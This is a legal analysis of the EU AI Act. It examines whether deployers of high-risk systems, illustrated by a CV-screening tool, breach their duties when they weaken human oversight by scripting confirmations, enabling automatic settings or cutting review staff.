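# When Deployers Loosen Human Oversight of High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act

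## Human oversight in the AI Act and three ways a deployer can loosen it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though many of its rules start later. The Act grades AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and much lighter ones for everything else. One requirement for high-risk systems is human oversight, which means people must be able to follow what a system is doing, overrule it and stop it.

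The organisation that builds a high-risk system is often not the one that uses it, and the two can want different things from human oversight. For example, a software company might sell a tool with a review step, and the customer might find that reviewing takes up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The customer might then switch the step off, choose a setting that skips it, or keep it but assign every review to one person with a long queue. Whether the customer has broken the law depends on how the Act divides responsibility between the two organisations.

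### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The builder is normally the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The customer is the deployer, a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal non-professional activity. An employer that writes its own recruitment software and uses it to hire is both provider and deployer, so no one else is responsible for the design.

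A system can become high-risk by two routes. The product route (Article 6(1)) covers AI that is a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

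Under the other route, Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the areas covered as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Recruitment software will often not be exempt, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

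For example, an employer buys a CV-screening system and uses it for all its vacancies. The system reads job applications, scores each one against the vacancy, and proposes an invitation or a rejection. No rejection goes out until a recruiter clicks to confirm it. The provider's instructions require a recruiter to review and confirm each rejection, know the system's weaknesses, and have the authority to overturn its proposals.

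Those instructions carry more legal weight than a manual usually would. The Act defines "instructions for use" as the information the provider gives the deployer about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's words therefore help determine what the system legally is. It is debatable whether "a recruiter confirms each rejection" is part of the CV-screening system's purpose or only a direction on how to run it. Use outside the intended purpose can be "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if it may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

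Before selling the system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the high-risk requirements. For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For Annex III systems, the provider mostly does the assessment itself, and outside bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to recital 43 of the amendment. The provider of the CV-screening system can therefore assess its own confirmation step, and no one outside the company has to check it before the first customer uses the system. The Act measures later changes to a system against what the provider foresaw or planned in this initial assessment.

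A provider that designs a review step today has little beyond the wording of Article 14 to assess it against. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a technical norm that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is presumed to comply. The October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one such standard so far, on quality management systems, with the rest still in development after two missed deadlines.

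### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 is the Act's provision on human oversight, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can *effectively* oversee them while they are in use. If the CV-screening system showed the recruiter only a name, a score and a confirm button, the recruiter could click the button but would seem to have too little information to oversee the system effectively.

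Under the second paragraph, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider therefore probably cannot design only for the ideal recruiter. People who face a long list of machine proposals and a single button will sometimes click without reading, and a provider would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen this.

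Under the third paragraph, the oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that sorts CVs which a recruiter will read anyway needs less oversight than one that sends out rejections. If the employer removes the confirmation step, the system has less oversight but needs more, because it is now more autonomous. Measures that were commensurate before therefore fall short by more than the loss of that step alone.

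The same paragraph divides the measures into two types. Built-in oversight measures are those the provider identifies and builds into the system before sale, when technically feasible (Article 14(3)(a)). Deployer-run oversight measures are those the provider identifies before sale as appropriate for the deployer to carry out (Article 14(3)(b)). The provider decides what the measure is in both cases. The Act allows "either one or both" types, so a provider may in principle leave all oversight to the deployer, as long as the result is commensurate with the risk. The CV-screening system uses both types: the software blocks the release of any unconfirmed rejection, and the deployer supplies a trained recruiter who reads the application.

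The fourth paragraph requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs, including for anomalies. The second is to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The third is to interpret the output correctly. The fourth is to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The fifth is to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. For the recruiter, this might mean a note that the system scores career gaps badly, an on-screen warning about over-reliance, the reasons behind each score, a button to reverse a rejection, and a way to pause the whole queue.

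All five are abilities, and Article 14(4) does not require anybody to exercise them. A recruiter who could overturn every proposal but never does is compatible with its wording, though that does not settle whether the recruiter is compatible with the rest of the Act. Within Article 14, the fifth paragraph, on remote biometric identification, comes closest to regulating actual decisions. The measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except where EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Even this rule describes what the measures must achieve, and it does not apply to recruitment.

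Article 14 concerns how the provider designs, develops and supplies the system. Although Article 14(3)(b) mentions measures for the deployer to implement, it describes them as a type of measure that the provider may choose. The better reading is therefore that Article 14 places no duty on deployers, and that an employer who removes the confirmation step does not infringe it by that act alone. The employer's legal position depends instead on Article 26, which contains the deployer's own duties; on the definition of intended purpose; and on Article 25, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page heads "Responsibilities along the AI value chain" and under which a deployer can in some circumstances become a provider.

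### Disabling, choosing a looser setting, thinning

This section distinguishes three ways a deployer can weaken human oversight, based on whether the software changes and what part the provider played. The Act itself does not list them.

A deployer disables a control when it defeats or removes a built-in oversight measure by means the provider did not offer. For example, someone in the employer's IT department writes a script that clicks "confirm" on each proposed rejection as it arrives. The system then logs confirmations for applications that no recruiter has seen.

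A deployer chooses a looser setting when it deliberately reduces human involvement by using an option the provider supplied. For example, the administrator's menu might contain the line "confirm automatically below a score of 30", switched off by default, and the employer switches it on without tampering with the system. The same provider wrote instructions requiring a recruiter to confirm each rejection, yet built a switch that makes those instructions impossible to follow. The instructions may reserve the switch for test runs, the provider's sales staff may have recommended it to busy customers, or nobody at the provider may ever have compared the menu with the manual. These cases differ in law because sales material counts towards the intended purpose along with the instructions.

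A deployer can thin the staffing without changing the software, by cutting the people, time, training or authority behind the oversight. If the employer goes from six recruiters to one, then on a day with 2,400 proposed rejections, that recruiter has 12 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A person still clicks to confirm every rejection. The employer could get much the same result with all six recruiters by dropping their training, or by letting them know that overturning the system's proposals will count against them.

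The division roughly matches the one in Article 14(3). Disabling a control removes a built-in measure, and cutting staff weakens one that the deployer runs. Choosing a looser setting also weakens a built-in measure, but the provider supplied that setting. An employer may well combine them, first cutting recruiters and then switching to the automatic option when the queue backs up.

How much protection remains after such cuts depends on how the provider split the oversight measures between the software and the deployer. If the employer in the example dismisses its last recruiter and changes nothing else, rejections pile up unsent because the software still requires a click. If the provider had only instructed the deployer to review rejections, without building a lock into the software, the same dismissal would let every rejection go out without review. Staffing cuts also leave different traces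 from a script or a changed setting. An inspector can find those in the system, whereas thin staffing may show up only in the time stamps and the payroll.

### When the rules start, and the guidance that is still missing

Deployers cannot breach Article 26 yet, because the part of the Act on high-risk systems, which also contains Articles 14 and 25, does not yet apply. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as the CV screener, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment that changed them is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July. In recital 40, the legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports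 that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and Council settled on fixed dates.

An employer that uses a script to automate the confirmation click in December 2026 therefore infringes no Article 26 duty, and no court has ruled on what those duties mean. Other law applies in the meantime, above all data protection law, and so does Article 4 of the AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required deployers of any AI system to address the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so deployers must now take measures to support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Giving recruiters no training at all may already be a problem under Article 4, but giving them only 12 seconds per application is not obviously one.

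Even after December 2027, some deployers will stay outside the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if those systems later undergo significant changes in their design. According to recital 39, a single unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. If the CV-screening system first went on sale in 2026, an employer could buy a copy in 2029 and still be exempt.

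Reducing oversight staff does not change a system's design, so as the Act is worded it would not bring an older system under the Act. Disabling a control might, if it counts as a "significant change". Recital 177 of the original Act equates that term in substance with substantial modification, the Act's term for certain unplanned changes after sale, but nobody has yet applied this test to a disabled review step. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

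On the product route, the amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and left it to the Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements due there by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the corresponding AI Act rules there. It may limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design duty in Article 14 and the rules in Article 25 on who counts as the provider, but not Article 26.

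Official guidance could settle some of these points, or at least show how the Commission interprets them. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on the practical implementation of the provisions on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the list. In January 2026 the Commission planned to develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026).

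The guidance released so far concerns which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published it in draft on 19 May, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the obligations of providers and deployers to future documents. Stakeholders had until 23 June to comment, and no final version appears to have followed. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and on substantial modification as still in development at the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act.

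As of early December 2026, neither of those two seems to have appeared, even as a draft. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Future of Life Institute, 24 November), reported a new Commission draft for deployers, but it is a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some of them must carry out before using an Annex III system. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The amended Article 96 sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law, but none for those on Articles 25 and 26.

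## Whether loosening oversight breaches the deployer's duties

Until the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 26, a deployer has to work out from the text of the Act how far it may loosen human oversight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change Article 26. The article's first two paragraphs contain the main duties on human oversight, and the duty in the first depends on what the provider wrote in the instructions for use.

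### How the provider's instructions bind the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Under Article 13(3)(d), they must also contain the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, both those built into the system and those the deployer carries out. If the provider of the CV-screening system relies on a recruiter to review and confirm each rejection, the instructions must say so.

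Article 26(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions. An employer that has bought the CV-screening system must therefore organise its hiring so that a recruiter confirms each rejection. If it decides to stop, it breaches Article 26(1), even if no applicant is harmed.

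Deployers must take measures, but they need not guarantee a result. If a recruiter confirms forty rejections unread, against clear company rules, the employer is not necessarily in breach. The same is probably true if an IT employee secretly installs a confirmation script, as long as the employer had sensible access controls and removed the script on finding it. The employer does not have this excuse if management ordered the script, or knew of it and did nothing.

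A deployer might object that some instructions only describe the system. For example, "recruiters can confirm or reverse each proposal" is not a command, and Article 13(3)(d) does not require the provider to phrase oversight measures as commands. The objection is weak for measures the deployer carries out, since Article 14(3)(b) defines them as measures for the deployer to implement. It is stronger for measures built into the system, because an employer that rarely uses the reverse button may still be using the system as described. That is no longer true if the employer removes the button.

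Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention the instructions for use, so it applies even if they are poor. It is also stricter than the softened AI literacy duty in Article 4, because the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the necessary training.

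### The freedom to organise one's own resources

A deployer's most obvious defence is Article 26(3), which makes the duties in the first two paragraphs "without prejudice" to its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. An employer could argue that this freedom covers the number of recruiters and the minutes each spends on an application. "Without prejudice" normally means that one rule does not limit another, so on this argument the freedom prevails if it conflicts with the duties. Article 26(1) also refers to paragraph 3, which suggests that the freedom qualifies the duty to follow the instructions from the start.

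But the stated purpose of this freedom is "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". An employer can choose which recruiters confirm rejections and in what shifts, but someone must still confirm them. The defence fails for a confirmation script because a script does not implement the provider's measure.

Article 26(3) is a better defence for staffing cuts than for dropping an oversight measure, because one overloaded recruiter is still implementing the measure to some extent. The question is then whether that recruiter has the necessary support required by Article 26(2). The employer could reply that paragraph 3 also limits paragraph 2 by protecting its freedom to organise its resources. That reply seems too broad, because if a deployer could withhold whatever oversight needs by calling it a resource decision, the requirement of necessary support would mean very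 little. No court has decided the point.

### Scripts and switches

Of the three ways of loosening oversight, disabling a control is the clearest breach. The instructions require a recruiter to confirm each rejection, but the employer's script means that no recruiter does. The employer probably also breaches Article 26(2). Even if six recruiters are still called overseers, they can no longer stop a rejection before it goes out, so they lack the authority or support the job needs.

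The provider may not have made such tampering difficult. Recital 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls where appropriate for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". It does not call for constraints that the deployer cannot override. Although a provider may still have to guard against some tampering as foreseeable misuse, Article 26 is the main legal barrier to a deployer removing the control.

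Choosing a looser setting is harder to judge, because the provider supplied the option. If the instructions reserve "confirm automatically below a score of 30" for test runs, an employer that uses it for real applicants breaches Article 26(1) just as it would with a script. The result should be the same if the instructions require a recruiter to confirm each rejection and never mention the setting, because the menu shows what the software can do, not how the provider has told the customer to use it.

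The employer does have a counterargument, because Article 3(15) does not limit instructions for use to one document. A help text next to the switch, or an email from the provider's support team recommending its use, might count as part of the instructions. The provider would then have given contradictory instructions, which is hard to reconcile with its own duty to give clear and correct ones, and the employer could plausibly claim that it followed one of them. That claim is much weaker if the employer noticed the contradiction and chose the cheaper option without asking.

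### How little time is too little

If an employer assigns fewer people to review applications, the provider's oversight measure formally stays in place, but each application gets less time. Suppose a smaller employer uses the CV-screening system for 400 applications a day, and the system's instructions require a recruiter to check every one. Three recruiters working seven-hour shifts would have about 3 minutes per application, two would have about 2 minutes, and one would have 63 seconds. These figures assume that the recruiters take no breaks and do no other work. If the sole recruiter loses an hour to breaks and email, the average falls to 54 seconds.

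The Act sets no minimum review time, and Article 26(2) does not mention time, so a duty to give reviewers enough of it would have to come from the word "support". That reading seems reasonable, because the paragraph lists support alongside competence, training and authority, so support must mean something further, and time to do the work is the most obvious candidate. But a breach of Article 26 can lead to a large fine, and a court may hesitate to punish an employer for missing a minimum that the Act never set.

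Support is "necessary" for a particular task, and the instructions describe that task. An employer can therefore work out how much support is needed from how long a careful check takes. If it takes 3 minutes, one recruiter can do 140 checks a day, and the other 260 applications get a worse check or none. If it takes 1 minute, one recruiter can just about manage all 400. So allowing 63 seconds per application is not unlawful in itself.

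The average review time can also be misleading. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence and 300 of the 400 applicants have none. If the recruiter can see this in 20 seconds, those applications take 100 minutes, which leaves more than 3 minutes for each of the remaining 100. One recruiter could genuinely review all 400 this way, but only by looking for the licence in each application. A recruiter who relies on the system to sort the easy cases from the hard ones checks very little in those 20 seconds.

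The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data processing by the EU's own institutions, gives the fullest official account of what reviewers need. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot settle what Article 26(2) means. But it treats sufficient review time as a condition of effective oversight and notes that the time needed depends on the judgement involved. A reviewer needs less time to confirm that a photo shows someone driving than to decide whether it shows a traffic offence. The EDPS also recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures, and working conditions in which people can override the system without fear of consequences.

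Two of its examples resemble staffing cuts. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking automated welfare debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

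A manager who bans overrides would take away the authority that Article 26(2) expressly requires reviewers to have. A breach is harder to establish when the problem is a heavy workload, because a regulator could rely only on the requirement that reviewers have "support". A throughput target falls between these two cases. A recruiter with a target of 400 applications a day may still overturn any proposal, but each application that needs a longer look makes the target harder to meet.

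In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) followed the paper with a checklist, which states that high-risk processing needs more formalised, robust and fail-safe oversight. It is for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to companies preparing for the AI Act.

An employer can test whether 63 seconds is enough. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer checks whether reviewers catch them. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The EDPS is less restrictive and describes X-ray screening in which the software inserts fictional threats into the operators' routine work. For CV screening, the employer could add an invented application with an obviously wrong score,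 which would put no real applicant at risk.

If three recruiters catch most of the planted errors and a single recruiter misses most of them, the employer will struggle to argue that the single recruiter has the necessary support. But there is no official pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests, such as checklists and quality thresholds, cannot easily cover effective human oversight.

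The employer might instead tell its one recruiter to check a sample of, say, 40 of the 400 applications a day, which would leave more than 10 minutes for each. This would probably produce better reviews, but it would breach Article 26(1) if the instructions require a check of every application. The EDPS accepts sampling as practical for large volumes but warns that the reviewer usually sees a decision only after it has taken effect, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

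### Vague instructions and permissive ones

If a provider writes only "ensure appropriate human oversight" in its instructions, it would probably breach Article 13, which requires the instructions to be complete and to contain the oversight measures. But almost any arrangement would comply with that instruction, so Article 26(1) would require little of the deployer. Article 26(2) would still require a competent person with authority and support, but neither provision would specify how often that person must review individual decisions.

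But vague instructions do not clearly help the deployer. The freedom in Article 26(3) concerns measures "indicated by the provider", and if the provider has indicated none, it is unclear what the freedom applies to. The Act does not expressly require the deployer to ask for better instructions, but an employer that asked and kept the reply would be in a better position than one that treated silence as permission.

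A European standard on human oversight may make such instructions rarer. The draft, prEN 18229-3, comes from a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The German edition appeared on 7 August 2026 and the public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to the German standards institute DIN's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The table of contents that DIN has published lists clauses on overload, the review of oversight assignments, measures for the deployer to implement, testing for automation bias, and the content of the instructions.

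VDE, a German electrical engineering association, described an earlier draft of the standard that combined logging, transparency and human oversight. Under that draft, the instructions were expected to cover organisational measures and the competence overseers need. If the final standard keeps this, a provider that follows it would have to tell the employer what competence a recruiter needs to oversee the system.

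According to DIN's summary, the draft standard mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would therefore affect most deployers only through the provider's instructions. A deployer that followed it would not be presumed to comply with Article 26, because harmonised standards create that presumption only for the requirements on the system itself.

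No result of the enquiry seems to be public yet. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets a draft AI standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. If that procedure covers this draft, the standard could be published fairly soon, and the enquiry comments would be held over for the next version.

The instructions may expressly permit the looser setting, for example by stating that customers may switch on automatic confirmation for scores below 30. An employer that does so is following the instructions, so Article 26(1) gives an authority no ground for complaint. The provider has to justify the option, because its system must still have oversight measures commensurate with the risk. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign competent people to whatever oversight remains, perhaps a recruiter who watches the overall results and can reverse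 rejections. Its wording does not require a person in every decision, although one could argue for that reading.

AESIA usually recommends that a human validate each action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is large. It does not particularly recommend review after the fact, because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes aid for families, a public official reviews each application and sets the final amount. The draft standard seems to leave more room for later review, as it lists "retrospective review measures" as one of three categories of oversight.

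In another part of the Spanish guide, AESIA leaves it to the deployer to determine the system's level of autonomy and asks it to document the level and the related procedure. The deployer can presumably choose only among the levels that the instructions allow, because under Article 14(3) the provider identifies the oversight measures. An employer might cite this part of the guide as permission to change the setting, but the guide is not binding and predates the amendment.

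### Two reviewers for remote biometric identification

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, the Act requires at least two people to verify each match separately (Article 14(5)). The provider must include this check in the instructions, which Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow. A casino that lets a single guard act on a match with its list of banned players would therefore be in breach. Article 26(3) lets the casino choose the two guards, but not reduce the number to one.

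What "separately" requires is less clear. The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. The second person can review what the first decided, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Independent judgment fits the word better, since a guard who sees a colleague's "yes" may simply agree. Review might still be enough if the second guard compares the faces afresh. The draft standard's clause on the independence of reviewers may settle how providers design the check.

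An inspector can also see this staffing cut in the system's logs, which Article 12(3)(d) requires to identify the people who verified each result. If the same guard appears twice, or one guard's confirmation always follows another's within a second, the inspector has reason to ask the casino for an explanation. If two guards share a password, however, the logs can't reliably show who verified a result.

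When police search recorded material in this way, Article 26(10) prohibits them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. This applies even where they are exempt from the two-person check, and whatever the provider's instructions contain.

### Monitoring, suspension and logs

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that use *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The provider's permission therefore does not fully protect the deployer. If an employer switches on automatic confirmation as the instructions allow, and then finds that the system rejects parents returning from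 leave far more often than other applicants, it must report this and suspend use.

The wording leaves a gap if the employer has departed from the instructions. Suppose it installed the script and then found the same pattern. Its use was never in accordance with the instructions, so on a literal reading it has no duty to report and suspend, although an employer that followed the instructions would. The legislators may have thought Article 26(1) covered this case because it already obliges the employer to return to the instructions, but doing so does not involve telling the authority.

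The gap covers only cases in which a recruiter following the instructions would have caught the errors. If the system scores parents unfairly, it would do so with a recruiter in place too, and the recruiter might miss many of the unfair scores. The employer then has reason to consider that even proper use may create the risk, so the duty applies. A court could extend the duty to cases within the gap by analogy, though it may be reluctant to do so where a fine is at stake.

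The duty to report serious incidents has no such limit. A serious incident under Article 3(49) includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so discriminatory rejections may qualify. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities, regardless of how it was using the system.

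Article 26(5) treats banks and other financial institutions as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. This concession does not cover the duties in Article 26(1) and (2), so a bank that cuts the staff who review credit decisions must still follow the system's instructions for use and give the remaining reviewers the necessary support. Article 26(4), on input data, also continues to apply to deployers that control that data. An employer that feeds badly scanned CVs into the system may breach it however many reviewers it has, but with fewer reviewers it is less likely to notice the problem.

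An authority that wants to prove a breach will probably start with the logs. High-risk systems must record events automatically, including events relevant to the deployer's monitoring. Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the provider hosts the software and controls the logs, the provider must keep them, and the authority can request them from it.

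AESIA recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. If the logs also include time stamps, an inspector could see 400 confirmations in a row, about a minute apart, with no proposal overturned. This pattern would suggest that the recruiter was clicking without reading, but would not prove it, because the proposals might all have been sound. Confirmations that arrive within a fraction of a second, day and night, would be much better evidence that a script was confirming the proposals.

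The Act expressly requires logs to name the reviewer only for remote biometric identification. The first part of the same draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging and went out for enquiry in May.

The logs will not record whether the recruiter had training or felt free to disagree. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations and reports that teams often present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Sharma would want to see a named reviewer, that person's authority to make decisions, what triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is a consultant's view from a small sample, and Article 26 does not list these documents. Still, an employer that has cut its staff and has none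 of these documents would have little evidence to offer in its defence.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe their oversight in writing before they first use the system, as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses a CV-screening system to hire therefore needs an assessment, unlike an ordinary private employer that uses the same system.

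The assessment must describe how the deployer implements the human oversight measures, according to the instructions for use. If the council considers during use that this or any other listed element has changed, it must take the necessary steps to update the information. The word "considers" may excuse a deployer that did not notice a change, but it would hardly excuse a council that cut its own reviewers from three to one.

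Article 27 does not forbid the cut. A council could comply by recording that one recruiter now has 63 seconds per application, although few would want to record this. Once the deployer has performed the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it is unclear from the text whether it must also notify the authority of an update. The authority might therefore still have a description of three reviewers long after two have left. Since the 2026 amendment, the deployer may refer to its data protection impact assessment, or include parts of it, where that already covers the same points. A change in staffing may then require the deployer to correct both documents.

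### Fines

A breach of Article 26 carries a fine of up to EUR 15 million or, for an undertaking, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99(4)). An employer with a turnover of EUR 1 billion risks up to EUR 30 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so one with a turnover of EUR 20 million risks at most EUR 600,000. The 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, the next size up.

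Article 99(4) does not list Article 27, so a deployer that lets its impact assessment go out of date faces no fine under that paragraph. It could still face a penalty under national law, because Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. The penalty will depend on national law, as will the extent to which public authorities, the main group that Article 27 covers, can be fined.

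There are two exceptions. The 2026 amendment allows the AI Office to fine breaches of provisions that Article 99(4) does not list, but only for the systems it supervises. It supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. EU institutions come under Article 100, which lets the EDPS impose fines of up to EUR 750,000 for breaches other than prohibited practices, and this appears to include breaches of Article 27.

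How a deployer loosened oversight is likely to affect the size of its fine. Under Article 99(7), authorities consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how many people it affected, and what the operator gained from it financially. A script written to avoid the confirmation step is hard to present as negligence, and an authority can calculate how much the employer saved in salaries by dismissing two recruiters. If the employer then presents the script's confirmations as human reviews when answering an official request, it risks a separate fine of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover for supplying misleading information.

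## Whether removing the human changes the intended purpose

An employer that removes the recruiter from its CV-screening system breaches Article 26. That breach does not in itself make the employer a provider, but changing the system's intended purpose can. If the system is already high-risk, a change to it that modifies its purpose may be a substantial modification, which makes the employer a provider. If the system is not high-risk, the employer becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c) when a new purpose makes the system high-risk. Whether removing the recruiter changes the intended purpose depends on whether the recruiter's involvement was part of that purpose.

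### Two readings of Article 3(12)

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as whatever use the provider means it to have, and counts the "conditions of use" that the provider specifies as part of that purpose. The deployer controls many of those conditions once the system is in use, so the provider's intention may not be the only thing that counts.

On one reading (the "conditions reading"), a required human reviewer is a condition of use and therefore part of the intended purpose. The CV-screening system's purpose is then to propose rejections for a recruiter to decide on. If a script confirms every proposal, the system decides alone, a use the provider never assessed.

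The practical case for this reading is strong. Suppose the provider found that 5% of proposed rejections were wrong, and accepted this because recruiters would catch most of them. If the system proposes 400 rejections a day, 20 are wrong. If recruiters catch 15 of these, five applicants a day are wrongly rejected, but without recruiters all 20 are. A conformity assessment is supposed to establish whether a system's risks are acceptable, but here nobody has assessed whether they are acceptable without recruiters.

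On the intent reading, by contrast, a deployer cannot change the provider's intended purpose by ignoring it. The employer's conduct is what the Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines as use "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose", so a deployer can depart from the purpose without changing it. The employer must still answer for the misuse under Article 26.

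The definition of instructions for use on the European Commission's page of definitions also supports the intent reading, because it refers to both "intended purpose and proper use". Mentioning both would be unnecessary if every direction on proper use were part of the purpose. An employer could argue that "a recruiter confirms each rejection" is a direction on proper use rather than part of the intended purpose.

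The intent reading also avoids treating every condition of use as part of the intended purpose. Instructions for a high-risk system may cover input file formats, software updates and staff training, which are all conditions of use in the ordinary sense. If they were all part of the purpose, an employer that skipped a training session would have departed from it, and almost any breach of instructions could be an argument for treating the deployer as a provider. There would then be little point in giving deployers a separate and lighter set of duties under the Act.

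Taken literally, though, the intent reading conflicts with Article 25(1)(c), which applies to deployers and others who "modify the intended purpose" of a system. They could never do that if only the original provider's intention counted. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system, and treats the new purpose, rather than any technical change, as the legal trigger. So a deployer can change a system's purpose by what it does with the system. There must be some difference between doing that and merely misusing the system, but the Act does not define it.

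One could distinguish conditions that define what the output is for from conditions on how to run the system well. "A recruiter takes the decision" defines the output as only a proposal, whereas "retrain recruiters every year" does not. Under the conditions reading, not every breach would then create a new purpose. It would also make sense to ask how settled the new practice is. An employer that skips confirmation for one afternoon because the recruiter is ill has not given the system a new purpose in any ordinary sense, but one that rewrites its hiring procedure around automatic rejection may have.

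### The CV-screening system under each reading

The answer depends largely on how generally one describes the purpose. Annex III, point 4(a), covers AI systems for recruitment or selection, in particular to analyse and filter job applications. On that description, the CV-screening system has the same purpose with or without a recruiter. But Article 3(12) refers to *specific* conditions of use, and the provider's own description may be much more detailed than Annex III's.

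The conditions reading is most convincing if the provider's statement of purpose mentions the recruiter, for example "a decision-support tool that proposes outcomes to a recruiter; not for automated rejection". An employer that installs a confirmation script is then using the system for a purpose the statement excludes. The employer could still argue that this is misuse, but hardly that the recruiter was an operating detail.

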